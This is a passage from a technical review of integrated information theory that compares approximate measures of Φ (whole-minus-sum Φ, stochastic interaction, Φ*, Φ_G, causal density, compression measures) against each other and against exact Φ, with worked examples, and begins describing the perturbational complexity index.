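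Neither failure is quite decisive. Mediano and colleagues point out that a negative whole-minus-sum Φ can be read as net redundancy, meaning that the parts' separate predictions overlap more than they complement each other. On that reading, a positive value shows that the whole predicts better than the parts, but a negative value doesn't rule this out, because overlap can hide it. Tegmark calls it debatable whether the lamps that share a coin toss are integrated. No information flows between them, but a common source links them.

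### Four measures that stay within bounds

The other four measures are never negative and never exceed the total information.

Integrated synergy, written ψ, comes from Griffith (2014), in *A Principled Infotheoretic φ-like Measure*. It subtracts everything that the parts reveal about the whole's next state without anyone having to combine them:

ψ = I(X;X′) − I∪(M₁, M₂, …; X′)

When several parts share information, the term I∪ counts it once, whereas whole-minus-sum Φ subtracts it once for each part. Calculating I∪ requires a definition of shared information, and researchers have not agreed on one. For the networks in their study, Mediano and colleagues set I∪ to the information that the single most informative part has about X′.

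Decoder-based integrated information, Φ*, is the measure that Oizumi and colleagues proposed in their 2015 paper. Imagine someone trying to work out the system's past from its present. With a correct model of the system, they can extract I(X;X′). Now give them a false model q, in which each part depends only on its own past:

q(x′|x) = Π p(m′|m)

Φ* = I(X;X′) − I*

I* is the information they can still extract with the false model. It is the largest value, over all positive β, of

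−Σ p(x′) log Σ p(x) q(x′|x)^β + Σ p(x,x′) log q(x′|x)^β

where β sets how confidently they use the false model. If every past state is equally likely, Φ* equals the original formula. So do whole-minus-sum Φ and stochastic interaction, which means that all three can claim to extend the original to real data.

Geometric integrated information, Φ_G, is the distance from the real system to the nearest one with no connections between the parts:

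Φ_G = min D( p(X,X′) ‖ q(X,X′) ), subject to q(M′|X) = q(M′|M) for every part

The minimum is over every distribution q in which each part's next state depends only on its own past. The parts of the disconnected system may still receive correlated noise, so correlation from a common source need not count as integration. Φ_G has no known closed formula, so one has to find the minimum numerically.

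Causal density (CD) is the average transfer entropy from one part to another, given the past of all the other parts:

CD = average over i ≠ j of I( Mᵢ ; Mⱼ′ | all parts except Mᵢ )

It is zero if the parts don't affect each other, and also if they are copies of each other, since a copy adds nothing to the prediction.

The papers that introduced these measures also split systems in different ways. To compare only the formulas, Mediano and colleagues tried every split into two equal halves for each of the six measures and kept the lowest value.

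### Two nodes, worked through

The simplest network in the study has two nodes. At each step, a node's new value is 0.4 times the sum of both nodes' current values, plus random noise with a variance of 1. The noise in the two nodes has correlation c, so it is independent when c is 0 and nearly identical when c is close to 1.

At each step, the sum of the two nodes is 0.8 times their previous sum plus noise, and the difference between them is pure noise. All the information about the future is therefore in the sum, whose correlation with its next value is 0.8. Two normally distributed quantities with correlation r share −½ ln(1 − r²) nats, so the total information is −½ ln(0.36) = 0.51 nats. Raising c increases the variance of the noise in the sum, but the variance of the sum grows in proportion, so the total stays the same.

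The sum has variance 2(1 + c)/0.36 and the difference has variance 2(1 − c). Each node is half the sum plus or minus half the difference, which gives three quantities:

- The variance of a node is v = (17 + 8c)/9.
- The correlation between a node and its own next value is r = 10(1 + c)/(17 + 8c).
- The correlation between the two nodes at one moment is s = (8 + 17c)/(17 + 8c).

At c = 0, r is 0.588, so each node shares 0.212 nats with its own future and whole-minus-sum Φ is 0.511 − 2 × 0.212 = 0.09. At c = 0.9, r is 0.785, so each node shares 0.479 nats with its own future and Φ falls to 0.511 − 2 × 0.479 = −0.45.

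Stochastic interaction adds the information the nodes share at one moment, −½ ln(1 − s²). This term increases from 0.125 nats at c = 0 to 1.309 nats at c = 0.9, so stochastic interaction rises from 0.21 to 0.86.

Calculating integrated synergy requires the information that a single node has about the next state of both nodes. Because this network is symmetric, that equals the information that both nodes have about the next state of one. Knowing both present values reduces the variance of that node's next state from v to that of the noise alone, so the information is ½ ln v. Synergy is 0.511 − 0.318 = 0.19 at c = 0 and 0.511 − 0.495 = 0.02 at c = 0.9.

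Causal density compares two predictions of a node, one from its own past and one from the pasts of both nodes. The first leaves a variance of v(1 − r²) and the second leaves a variance of 1, so causal density is ½ ln(v(1 − r²)). The remaining two measures require a numerical search. For Φ_G, each node in the nearest disconnected system keeps about 0.62 of its own value, and c cancels out of the distance to that system.

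The results, in nats, are:

| | c = 0 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.6 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total information, I(X;X′) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Integrated synergy ψ | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Decoder-based Φ* | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Geometric Φ_G | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
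| Causal density | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The connections are the same in every column, yet one measure rises, four fall and one stays the same. Whole-minus-sum Φ becomes negative at c ≈ 0.15, and stochastic interaction exceeds the total information above c ≈ 0.77. Oizumi and colleagues also tried the case with no connections, where the past predicts nothing. Whole-minus-sum Φ and Φ* are zero in that case, but stochastic interaction is still 0.83 nats when c = 0.9.

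Mediano and colleagues argue in the published version of the study, *Measuring Integrated Information* (2018), that a good measure should approach zero as c approaches 1, because the whole is then just a collection of copies of its parts. Only synergy, Φ* and causal density do. Whole-minus-sum Φ approaches −0.51, and stochastic interaction grows without limit. The argument is reasonable if integration means what the whole adds to its parts. Someone who wants to know how strongly the nodes influence each other might prefer Φ_G, which stays steady, because that influence never changed. But the steadiness may be specific to this kind of network, since an anonymous reviewer told them that Φ_G falls as noise correlation rises in discrete systems.

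### Eight nodes

The larger networks had eight nodes and the same kind of dynamics. One was a network that Barrett and Seth had bred for high whole-minus-sum Φ with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. Mediano and colleagues also generated random networks, 50 for each combination of connection density and noise correlation, and averaged the results. The effect of raising the noise correlation depended on the network:

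| | Two nodes | Optimised network | Random networks, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total information | No change | No change | Rises |
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | Falls below zero | Stays positive | Falls |
| Stochastic interaction | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Integrated synergy ψ | Falls | Rises slightly | Falls |
| Decoder-based Φ* | Falls | Falls slightly | Rises |
| Geometric Φ_G | No change | Rises slightly | Rises |
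| Causal density | Falls | Falls slightly | Falls |

Synergy and Φ* behave almost identically in the two-node network but move in opposite directions in both larger tests. Of the six measures, only stochastic interaction and causal density keep the same direction throughout, and they move opposite to each other.

The study also tested the idea, from the literature on complex systems, that a measure of complexity should be highest somewhere between two extremes. A system in which everything moves together is simple, and so is one in which nothing affects anything else. Mediano and colleagues plotted the measures for random networks against the average correlation between nodes. Synergy, Φ*, Φ_G and causal density peaked at intermediate correlations. Stochastic interaction had a slight peak but mostly rose with correlation, and whole-minus-sum Φ mostly fell. The networks were spread fairly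 evenly over the range, so the peaks were not just due to more networks there.

All the measures except Φ_G were also highest at an intermediate density of connections, partly because Mediano and colleagues held the overall coupling strength fixed, so adding connections made each connection weaker.

### Similar rankings, opposite responses

The measures looked much more alike in another test, where Mediano and colleagues compared six ways of wiring eight nodes, with no noise correlation. The first column below lists measures that gave identical rankings.

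| Measures | Networks, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Total information, synergy, Φ_G | One-way ring, optimised (weighted), two-way ring, small-world, optimised (binary), fully connected |
| Whole-minus-sum Φ, Φ* | One-way ring, optimised (weighted), optimised (binary), small-world, two-way ring, fully connected |
| Stochastic interaction, causal density | Optimised (weighted), one-way ring, optimised (binary), two-way ring, small-world, fully connected |

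The rank correlation between any two of the six measures is at least 0.77. It is 0.89 for whole-minus-sum Φ and stochastic interaction, even though one fell and the other rose in the two-node network.

The likely reason is that these six networks differ widely in total information. Mediano and colleagues scaled each network to a spectral radius of 0.9, so the most persistent pattern of activity in each one keeps 90% of its strength at each step. In the one-way ring, every pattern is equally persistent, and each of the eight links carries 0.83 nats, for a total of 6.64. In the fully connected network, only the average of all the nodes persists and everything else fades almost at once, so the total is 0.89 nats. The two-way ring has a total of 2.70 nats.

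Cutting the one-way ring in half severs two links, so whole-minus-sum Φ is 2 × 0.83 = 1.66 nats. Stochastic interaction is also 1.66 nats, because the ring's nodes are uncorrelated at any one moment. The fully connected network has 0.89 nats of information in total, so a measure that cannot exceed the total is at most 0.89 there. Very different formulas can therefore rank the ring above the fully connected network simply because the ring has much more total information.

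The two-node test removes that common influence. The total stays at 0.51 nats while c changes, so any change in a measure comes from how its formula treats correlation between the parts, which is where the formulas differ. Stochastic interaction is whole-minus-sum Φ plus that correlation. As c rises, the correlation grows faster than whole-minus-sum Φ falls, so stochastic interaction rises.

Tegmark found the same pattern with stochastic interaction and Φ*. The two measures had similar values in 3,000 randomly generated cases. But for two bits that are always equal and take a new random value at each step, stochastic interaction is 1 bit and Φ* is 0. Random cases seldom have correlated noise that strong, so testing more of them was unlikely to reveal the difference.

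The highest-scoring networks were also not the ones that network theorists would call complex. The small-world index, which is high for networks with both tight local clusters and short paths between distant nodes, ranks the one-way ring last. Mediano and colleagues report a rank correlation of about −0.4 between this index and the rankings by total information, synergy, Φ_G and Φ*. The rankings they print give weaker correlations, −0.2 for the first three measures and 0.03 for Φ*. With only six networks, none of these values is distinguishable from zero, so the safest reading is that the measures don't follow the index.

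Rescaling the networks can also change their ranking by a single measure, even when the pattern of connections stays the same. The one-way ring has a higher whole-minus-sum Φ than the two networks that Barrett and Seth optimised for that measure. But if all the networks are scaled to a spectral radius of 0.5, as Barrett and Seth did, the two optimised networks come first.

### Choosing by requirements

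One way to settle the disagreement is to list the properties that a measure must have and discard those that lack them. Tegmark did this systematically. A measure in this family compares the real system with an approximation in which the two parts don't interact, and its designer has to make four choices:

- how to construct the approximation (five options)
- which states to compare, such as the future of the whole system or of one part (four options)
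- what to treat as known about the present state (three options)
- how to measure the distance between two probability distributions (seven options).

That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 7 = 420 combinations. Most are always zero, undefined or identical to another combination. If distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual choice, 21 distinct measures remain.

Tegmark then removed those with serious flaws. Whole-minus-sum Φ went because it can be negative. Others went because they can be positive for two parts that have nothing to do with each other, or because they are zero for every deterministic system. After combining some of the remaining measures in pairs, Tegmark had seven attractive candidates, including stochastic interaction, Φ* and the measure from version 3.0. (Synergy and Φ_G do not fit the scheme, so this process neither supports nor excludes them.)

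The measures that meet the requirements still disagree, as the example of the two equal bits shows. Which measures pass also depends on which requirements are imposed. Stochastic interaction meets Tegmark's requirements but fails the rule that a measure must not exceed the total information. Integrated information theory also requires a measure to be zero when influence runs only one way, and both stochastic interaction and Φ* fail this requirement. Tegmark built three of the seven candidates to meet it by taking the smaller of a measure for causes and a measure for effects.

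### The original measure also behaves oddly

One could also prefer whichever measure stays closest to the Φ of version 2.0, but Griffith found small networks in which that Φ is hard to accept.

In one of them, unit A turns on if either unit was on, and unit B copies A's last state. Suppose A is now on and B is off. B's state shows that A was off before, so B must have been on, and the whole system's present state determines its past state with certainty. Given only A's present state, the probability that A was off is 1/3. B's present state gives no information about B's own past, so the probability that B was on is 1/2. Together, the separate parts give the true past state a probability of 1/6, which is worse than the 1/4 from guessing. Φ is therefore log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits, although two on/off units can hold only 2 bits. The average over all states is 1.19 bits, so the problem appears only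 in individual states, but the theory defines Φ for individual states.

Griffith's second example starts with an AND gate and a unit that is always off. Their average Φ is 0.5 bits. Replacing the idle unit with a second AND gate that reads the same inputs lowers Φ to 0.19 bits, although the new gate does more than the old unit. The pair as a whole still has 0.81 bits of information about its past, but the second unit now has some information about its own past, and the formula subtracts that.

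The third example compares two networks of four units. In one, the units pass their states around a ring. In the other, every unit takes input from all four, and each has a different threshold for turning on. Griffith expected the second to be more integrated, since its units differ and all work together. But its average Φ is 1.65 bits, compared with 2 bits for the ring.

Griffith designed synergy to avoid these results, but it also has surprising consequences. The two lamps that copy each other have a Φ of 2 bits in version 2.0, but Griffith argues that their synergy should be zero, because moving information from one place to another doesn't combine it with anything. The simpler rule that Mediano and colleagues used would give the lamps a synergy of 1 bit. More data can't settle which of these values is right, because the choice depends on what integration is.

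### What disagreement proves

When stochastic interaction rises and synergy falls, at most one of them can match the direction of change in any single quantity. Both may be wrong, since the quantity may have stayed constant, as Φ_G did in the two-node network. We can't tell from the disagreement alone which measure is right, if either is.

Going with the majority of the measures doesn't help much either. Synergy, Φ* and causal density all fall in the two-node network, but they agree because all three are designed so that a part that only duplicates another adds nothing. They also disagree with one another in the larger networks.

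Exact Φ could not settle the disagreement between the measures in the two-node case either, because the nodes take continuous values and, whenever c is above zero, violate the theory's assumption that nodes update independently.

The measures may also track different quantities, in which case several could be right. In the preprint, Mediano and colleagues recommend synergy, Φ* and causal density as measures of integrated information. In the published version, *Measuring Integrated Information*, they recommend the same three as measures of dynamical complexity, a balance between parts acting together and parts acting independently. The simulations support the second recommendation better because they tested for that balance. In both versions, Mediano and colleagues caution against treating any of the six as an approximation to the Φ of version 2.0 or 3.0 of the theory.

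The choice of measure can determine whether integrated information appears to rise or fall. A researcher who compared the two-node network at c = 0.3 and c = 0.9 could correctly calculate an increase, a decrease or no change, depending on which measure with Φ or "integrated" in its name they used.

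## How cheap measures compare with exact Φ in small networks

The six measures in the previous section disagreed about networks that have no exact Φ to check them against. Nilsen and colleagues generated 2,032 small random networks for which Φ can be calculated exactly. They calculated Φ, as defined in integrated information theory 3.0, in 61,224 states and compared it with 14 measures that are easier to compute, including Φ* and stochastic interaction.

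### The networks and the data

Nilsen and colleagues used 131 networks with three nodes, 675 with four, 866 with five and 360 with six. Each node is either on or off. Each connection has a weight of +1 or −1, and a node turns on if the weights of its connections from nodes that are on add up to at least 1. They varied how dense the connections were and how many were negative, and threw out any network that was a relabelled copy of another.

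These networks are deterministic, so the table of transitions follows directly from the wiring. But some of the easily computed measures need a time series, so Nilsen and colleagues ran each network from every one of its states in turn and joined the runs end to end. A single run would give little to measure, because these networks soon settle into a fixed state or a repeating cycle. If all the nodes are off, for example, none receives any input and the network stays off. Resetting the network is similar to what neuroscientists do when they disturb the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the response.

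Φ is defined for a network in a particular state, while most of its proxies give one number for the whole network. Nilsen and colleagues compared these proxies with peak Φ, the highest Φ a network has in any state. Nao Tsuchiya, a neuroscientist who reviewed the paper, warned that the peak could be misleading, because a network with high Φ in one state and very low Φ in every other would still count as highly integrated. But the results barely changed when Nilsen and colleagues used average Φ instead, which had a correlation of about 0.92 with the peak.

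### The 14 measures and their scores

Five of the measures are shortcuts within the calculation of Φ, including "cut one" and "no new concepts", which came up earlier. "Whole system" skips the search for the complex and assumes that it is the entire network. "Iterative cut" first removes nodes that have no inputs, no outputs or only one possible state, then assumes that the complex is all the remaining nodes. The fifth shortcut calculates Φ exactly in a few randomly chosen states and estimates peak Φ from those.

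Two measures are older forms of Φ: version 2.0 and a hybrid called 2.5, which considers effects as well as causes and takes the minimum over both.

D1 and D2 measure how varied a network's states are. D1 is the number of states that have a predecessor. In the earlier example with an OR, an AND and an XOR gate, no state leads to 010 or 011, so D1 is 6 out of a possible 8. D2 is the sum of u(1 − u) over all nodes, where u is the probability that a node will be on at the next step if all present states are equally likely. In the example, u is 3/4 for the OR gate, 1/4 for the AND gate and 1/2 for the XOR gate, so D2 is 0.625 out of a possible 0.75.

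The other five measures use only the time series. Coalition entropy is the entropy of the states the network visits. Lempel–Ziv complexity reflects how hard a series is to compress. A common method is to go through the series, start a new phrase after each pattern that has not occurred before, and count the phrases. The sequence 0101010101010101 has three phrases, while 0001101001000101 has six. The last three measures are Φ*, stochastic interaction and a form of mutual information from version 1.0 of the theory.

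| Measure | Correlation with peak Φ | Correlation with Φ in each state | Correlation with peak Φ, excluding networks at 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new concepts | 0.999 | 0.999 | Little change |
| Cut one | 0.999 | 0.999 | Little change |
| Iterative cut | 0.987 | 0.955 | Little change |
| Whole system | 0.977 | 0.936 | Little change |
| Five random states | 0.859 | – | – |
| Φ, version 2.0 | 0.838 | 0.622 | Lower |
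| Φ, hybrid 2.5 | 0.832 | 0.473 | Lower |
| D1 | 0.827 | – | 0.703 |
| Φ* | 0.816 | – | 0.698 |
| Lempel–Ziv complexity | 0.722 | – | 0.616 |
| D2 | 0.718 | – | Lower |
| Coalition entropy | 0.711 | – | Lower |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.537 | – | Lower |
| Mutual information | 0.306 | – | Lower |

The results for the shortcuts are ordinary correlations, and those for the other measures are rank correlations. For the other measures, Nilsen and colleagues ran out of time on 51 of the six-node networks, which left 1,981.

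The shortcuts' small errors were in the expected directions. "Cut one" gives an upper bound and overestimated peak Φ by about 4%. "Whole system" estimates tended to be too low, because no subsystem can have a higher Φ than the complex.

Φ* and stochastic interaction both derive from version 2.0, so the results for version 2.0 also affect how much one can expect from them. Even a perfect estimate of version 2.0 would have a correlation of only 0.622 with version 3.0 in individual states. The hybrid is defined more like version 3.0, but its correlation with version 3.0 is even lower.

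### Networks with a Φ of zero or one

Most of the networks had a peak Φ of exactly 0 or 1. A value of 0 means the network can be split into parts without losing anything. This can happen even in a network with loops, if the loops depend on negative connections and all the positive connections run forward. A value of 1 usually means the complex is a simple one-way ring.

When Nilsen and colleagues left these networks out, the rank correlation fell from 0.827 to 0.703 for D1, from 0.816 to 0.698 for Φ*, and from 0.722 to 0.616 for Lempel–Ziv complexity. Much of the original agreement therefore came from the measures' ability to distinguish trivial networks from the others, which inflates a correlation as described earlier.

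If both sets of values are roughly bell-shaped, a measure with a rank correlation of 0.70 would put two randomly chosen networks in the right order about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That may be enough to compare the averages of two large groups of networks, which is the use Nilsen and colleagues suggest. They call the measures unreliable for individual networks.

Both 0.82 and 0.70 are valid, and which one to use depends on the question. The higher figure includes networks with zero Φ, so it suits someone who wants to know whether a network is integrated at all. Nilsen and colleagues think that a test for this that needs little computation would be valuable in its own right. The lower figure is the better guide to which of two integrated networks has more Φ.

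### Low scores are more informative than high ones

For most of the measures, nearly all networks with low scores had a low Φ, but networks with high scores had anything from a low Φ to a high one. A low score on these measures is therefore decent evidence that Φ is low, but a high score is poor evidence that it is high. Coalition entropy, stochastic interaction and mutual information did not show this pattern.

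A ring of three nodes, each copying its neighbour, shows how this can happen. Every state has exactly one predecessor, so D1 is 8, the maximum. Each node is on half the time, so D2 is also at its maximum of 0.75. But Φ is only 1. The network of OR, AND and XOR gates has lower scores on both measures but a higher Φ, 1.92 in state 100. Each node added to the ring doubles D1 and leaves Φ at 1.

The pattern in the other direction has a mathematical reason. Φ depends on how well a network's present state narrows down both its past and its future. If many states lead to the same next state, that next state does little to narrow down the past. The network's average Φ therefore has an upper limit that falls as D1 or D2 falls. Because this limit applies only to the average, a network with few reachable states could still have a high Φ in one of them if its Φ was low in the others.

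Lempel–Ziv complexity has a similar weakness. If each lamp in a group is switched on or off by its own coin tosses, the resulting series is very hard to compress, yet the lamps have no integration. This problem could not arise in Nilsen and colleagues' networks, which contained no noise, but it would in a brain recording. The researchers say that interpreting the measure requires some knowledge of the system's structure.

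Φ* scores formed two clusters, one in which Φ* rose with Φ and one of networks with a high Φ* and a low Φ. Nilsen and colleagues think the way Φ* cuts a system may partly explain this. Version 3.0 cuts connections in one direction only, so one-way influence does not count. Φ*, stochastic interaction and mutual information separate the parts completely, so they count a one-way connection as integration and therefore overestimate integration in feed-forward networks and rings.

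Their other explanation is that version 3.0 computes Φ from every subset of nodes, while the faster measures treat the network as a whole. They suggest that future measures should combine values from many subsets. *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal in Drosophila* applies one such measure to recordings from fruit flies. It consists of the small-φ values of all the mechanisms among four recording channels and omits the final step of cutting the whole system. It takes less computation than Φ, which requires these values as an intermediate step, but it still requires a search over every mechanism.

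Calculating Φ also requires searching all subsystems for the complex, while Nilsen and colleagues applied the time-series measures only to the whole network. This difference probably matters less, at least at this size, because "whole system" skips the same search and still has a correlation of 0.977 with the peak.

### No measure based on data follows Φ from state to state

Φ* and Lempel–Ziv complexity each give one value for a whole time series, so they cannot show how Φ differs between a network's states. Nilsen and colleagues tried to get around this by starting a network in a given state, letting it run without resets, and calculating the measures from that run alone. The resulting values did not track the Φ of the starting state.

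Tsuchiya doubted this test because the runs were so long that the starting state might hardly matter. For example, two states that lead into the same cycle produce series that differ only in their first few steps. Experiments with magnetic pulses use only the first part of the brain's response for this reason. Nilsen and colleagues replied that nobody knows how many steps of an abstract network correspond to a given stretch of EEG. They moved these results to an appendix and renamed the measures "initial state dependent". A shorter run might have done better, but they did not identify a length that works.

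Run length also affects the comparisons with peak Φ. All the measures based on time series depend on the amount of data, so Nilsen and colleagues made the series equally long in bits for networks of every size. As a result, most runs were long enough for the network to settle down, and much of the data is repetition. The theory, by contrast, gives rare and common states equal weight. The low figures for stochastic interaction and mutual information may therefore be partly due to the data rather than the formulas.

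### Evolved agents

Nilsen and colleagues note that earlier work found lower correlations between Φ and measures such as D1 and Lempel–Ziv complexity. That work used "animats", simulated agents with a few sensors and motors connected by a small network of logic gates. A genetic algorithm evolved 56 of them for high Φ. Adjusted for network size, the correlation of average Φ was 0.67 with D1 and 0.45 with D2. The correlation with Lempel–Ziv complexity, calculated from the agents' responses to varied inputs, was 0.41.

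Nilsen and colleagues considered three explanations for the gap. The earlier work used average Φ instead of the peak, and calculated the measures on the complex instead of the whole network. Neither choice made much difference in their networks. The remaining explanation was the type of node, since an animat's nodes can follow any logical rule, while the nodes in Nilsen's networks could only add up inputs and compare the total with a threshold.

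Part of the difference has a simpler explanation. The genetic algorithm selected for Φ, so the animats all had integrated networks, and no cluster of zero-Φ networks could raise the correlation. The fair comparison for D1's 0.67 is therefore 0.703, not 0.827. With only 56 agents, the 95% confidence interval around 0.67 runs from about 0.49 to 0.79, so the two results are compatible. For Lempel–Ziv complexity, the gap between 0.41 and 0.616 is wider, and the type of node or the use of outside inputs may account for some of it.

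### A measure based on compression

Virmani and Nagaraj (2016), in *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information*, proposed a substitute for Φ that needs no search over partitions. They feed a random series of 200 values into one node, record the other nodes, and measure how hard each recording is to compress. They repeat this with a constant series, subtract each node's second result from its first, and add up the differences. They do this for every node and take the largest total as the network's value. In the network of OR, AND and XOR gates, driving the OR gate gives 0.241 for the AND gate and 0.307 for the XOR gate, a total of 0.548. Driving the other two gates gives totals of 0.537 and 0.467, so the network's value is 0.548.

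Virmani and Nagaraj compared the measure with average Φ in 46 networks of three to five gates, where every gate had connections to and from every other. They report that the two gave very similar rankings of the three-gate networks and somewhat similar rankings of the larger ones.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the order is easy to reproduce. The average Φ in their three-gate networks depends mostly on the number of XOR gates. It is 3.0 with three XOR gates, 2.57 with two, between 0.95 and 1.70 with one, and about 0.3 with none. Across the ten networks, the number of XOR gates has a rank correlation of 0.96 with average Φ. A measure could therefore match this order just by responding to how unpredictable each gate's output is. Virmani and Nagaraj show that both quantities rise almost linearly with the entropy of the gates.

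Their averages also include states that a network can never enter. Three XOR gates can reach only four of their eight states. Φ is 1.875 in each of those four and 4.125 in each of the others, which gives the average of 3.0. Averaging over only the reachable states lowers this network's Φ to 1.875 and moves it from the top of the ranking to below the network of two XOR gates and an OR gate, at 2.03.

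Φ ranges from 0.25 to 1.92 across the states of the OR, AND and XOR network. Virmani and Nagaraj's measure hardly changes with the network's current state, which they count as an advantage. It may track the average Φ, but it cannot track how Φ varies between states.

A year later, Jois and Nagaraj (2017), in *Simulation Study of Two Measures of Integrated Information*, applied the measure to five networks of eight nodes and compared it with version 1.0 of Φ:

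| Network | Φ, version 1.0 | Compression measure |
|---|---|---|
| One-way path | 10.13 | 4.3266 |
| One-way ring | 20.25 | 4.3266 |
| Two-way ring | 40.51 | 4.3266 |
| Star, from the hub outwards | 10.82 | 4.3266 |
| Star, inwards to the hub | 10.82 | 0.6181 |

Four networks have the same score even though their Φ differs by up to a factor of four. Jois and Nagaraj count this in the measure's favour, arguing that the networks should integrate the same amount of information because they are all connected and have equally unpredictable nodes.

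In these simulations, the measure seems instead to be the largest number of other nodes that any single node can influence, multiplied by a constant. The higher score is seven times the lower one. In each of the first four networks, at least one node can influence all seven others, while in the inward star each outer node can influence only the hub. The same pattern holds in the random networks, where the scores of 4.3618, 1.8693 and 1.2462 are seven, three and two times 0.6231.

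The compression measure gives a path and a ring the same score, so it does not measure integration in the sense of version 3.0. In that version, the path and both stars have a Φ of exactly zero because they have no loops, while a ring's Φ can be positive. Jois and Nagaraj ran each simulation only once, but chance is unlikely to produce such exact multiples.

### Comparisons with version 4.0

Researchers have tested cheap measures much less against the current version of the theory. *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* reports one comparison, on simulated agents that learn to steer around a track without touching the walls. There were 1,000 agents with two internal nodes, 1,000 with three and 1,000 with four. The cheap measures were a measure related to version 2.0 and multi-information, which is the sum of the variables' separate entropies minus their joint entropy.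 The Φ of version 3.0 and system φ each correlated more strongly with the capital Φ of version 4.0 than either cheap measure did. This is unsurprising for multi-information, which also covers what the agent senses and does, while Φ concerns only the internal nodes.

The study's main question was whether agents that predict their surroundings better also have more integrated information, and the answer depended on the measure. In four-node agents, both cheap measures were strongly related to good prediction, and the Φ of version 3.0 somewhat less so. In a separate step-by-step analysis, the correlation between prediction error and the Φ of version 4.0 was only between 0 and −0.2. The study concludes that prediction is related to information flow inside the agent, but not necessarily to Φ. Someone who calculated only the cheap measures could easily have missed this distinction.

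Version 4.0 also makes exact tracking harder because it chooses the cut with the smallest loss per connection but reports that cut's total loss. In the earlier example, it chooses a cut that severs nine connections and loses 1.8, or 0.2 per connection, over one that severs five. If the second cut loses slightly more than 1, a tiny change in the network can bring its loss just below 1. Version 4.0 then chooses the second cut, and φ drops from 1.8 to about 1.

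He and colleagues call such jumps "cliffs" and found 849 by making small changes to 400 random four-unit networks. Nearly all changed φ by 25% to 100%. They also fitted model networks to 262,144 observed transitions. The models predicted the transitions almost perfectly, but 1% of the models gave a φ that was off by more than 20%. A cheap measure that varies smoothly with a network's wiring must be far from φ on at least one side of a large cliff, even if it ranks most networks correctly.

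### Accuracy against savings

The shortcuts that agree best with exact Φ save little computing time. "Cut one" reduced the time for one ring of seven gates by about three quarters, but Hosaka (2025) found an average saving of less than 10% in random seven-node systems in *Graph neural networks for integrated information and major complex estimation*. "Cut one" simplifies only the search over cuts of the whole system, and the search over mechanisms and purviews remains.

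Calculating Φ in fewer states trades accuracy for speed more gradually. Nilsen and colleagues' estimate of peak Φ had a correlation of 0.688 with the true peak when they used one random state, 0.859 with five and 0.893 with fifteen. For a six-node network, which has 64 states, using five of them reduces the work about thirteenfold. But in the worst case each additional node multiplies the work by more than 53, so using five states of a seven-node network would still take more work than using all 64 states of a six-node network.

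Hosaka trained a neural network to estimate Φ instead of calculating it, using exact values of Φ from version 3.0 for 3,000 random systems of five to seven noisy nodes. The network's inputs described each system's wiring, its noise and how predictable each node was. On systems held back from training, its estimates had a correlation of 0.745 with exact Φ, and it identified the complex exactly in 58% of cases. An exact calculation for one seven-node system took more than 30 minutes on average, while the trained network processed 1,000 such systems in under two seconds.

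Its errors resemble those of the other cheap measures. It was fairly accurate when Φ was low and unreliable when Φ was high, partly because high values were rare in the training data. It also seems to rely more on the system than on the state. The present state affects only one of the inputs, and without that input the correlation was still 0.706. Each system appeared in only one state, so the test could not show whether the estimates follow Φ as a system changes state.

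When Hosaka trained the network only on systems of five and six nodes, its correlation on seven-node systems was 0.68, about the same as the 0.67 it achieved when the training included seven-node systems. At 10 to 100 nodes, however, its estimates for densely connected systems fell well below what the exact values in small systems would suggest.

The measures also require different information about a system. D1 is quick to calculate but requires the complete table of transitions, which researchers can't obtain for large systems. Φ* and Lempel–Ziv complexity need only a recording, so researchers can apply them to brains, where there is no exact Φ to check them against. *Different Approximation Methods for Calculation of Integrated Information Coefficient in the Brain* (Nazhestkin and Svarnik, 2022) reports that several approximations followed the trends of Φ in the rat hippocampus during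 learning. It also says that exact calculation is not feasible for recordings from many neurons, and at that scale researchers can only check whether the approximations agree with each other.

In these tests against version 3.0, the computing time for every measure with a correlation above 0.9 still grows exponentially with system size. Among measures that need only a recording of the system's activity, Φ* had the highest correlation, at 0.816 for all networks and 0.698 without the trivial ones.

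## Predicting an outcome without measuring the quantity

People usually want to know Φ in order to learn something else. A doctor treating an unresponsive patient, for example, wants to know whether the patient is conscious, and Φ helps only if consciousness depends on it, as integrated information theory holds. Using an easily computed measure of Φ to judge consciousness therefore assumes that the measure tracks Φ and that Φ tracks consciousness. The tests on small networks checked only the first assumption. Researchers can also test a measure directly against consciousness, without using Φ.

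A measure can pass this direct check even if the theory behind it is wrong. Suppose someone believes that children with bigger brains read better, and uses shoe size as a stand-in for brain size. In a primary school, shoe size will predict reading ability quite well, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. The belief about brains could still be wrong, and shoe size would not predict reading ability among children of the same age.

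Barrett and colleagues call the perturbational complexity index (PCI) the most successful proxy for Φ. PCI has tracked consciousness well in direct tests, but nobody has compared it with the Φ of a brain.

### From a magnetic pulse to a number

Casali and colleagues (2013) introduced PCI in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a pulse into the cortex, and an EEG with 60 electrodes records the first 300 milliseconds of the response. The researchers repeat this a hundred times or more and average the recordings, which removes most of the activity unrelated to the pulse. They use the average to estimate the electrical current at many points in the cortex. They record the results in a table with a row for each point and a column for each moment, writing 1 where the pulse caused a statistically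 significant current and 0 elsewhere.

PCI reflects how hard this table is to compress. In the form given by Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, it is

PCI = c × log₂ L / (L × H)

where L is the number of entries in the table, c is the number of distinct patterns that the Lempel–Ziv method finds, and H is the entropy of a single entry, given the overall proportion of ones. A long random table with the same proportion of ones would score about 1.

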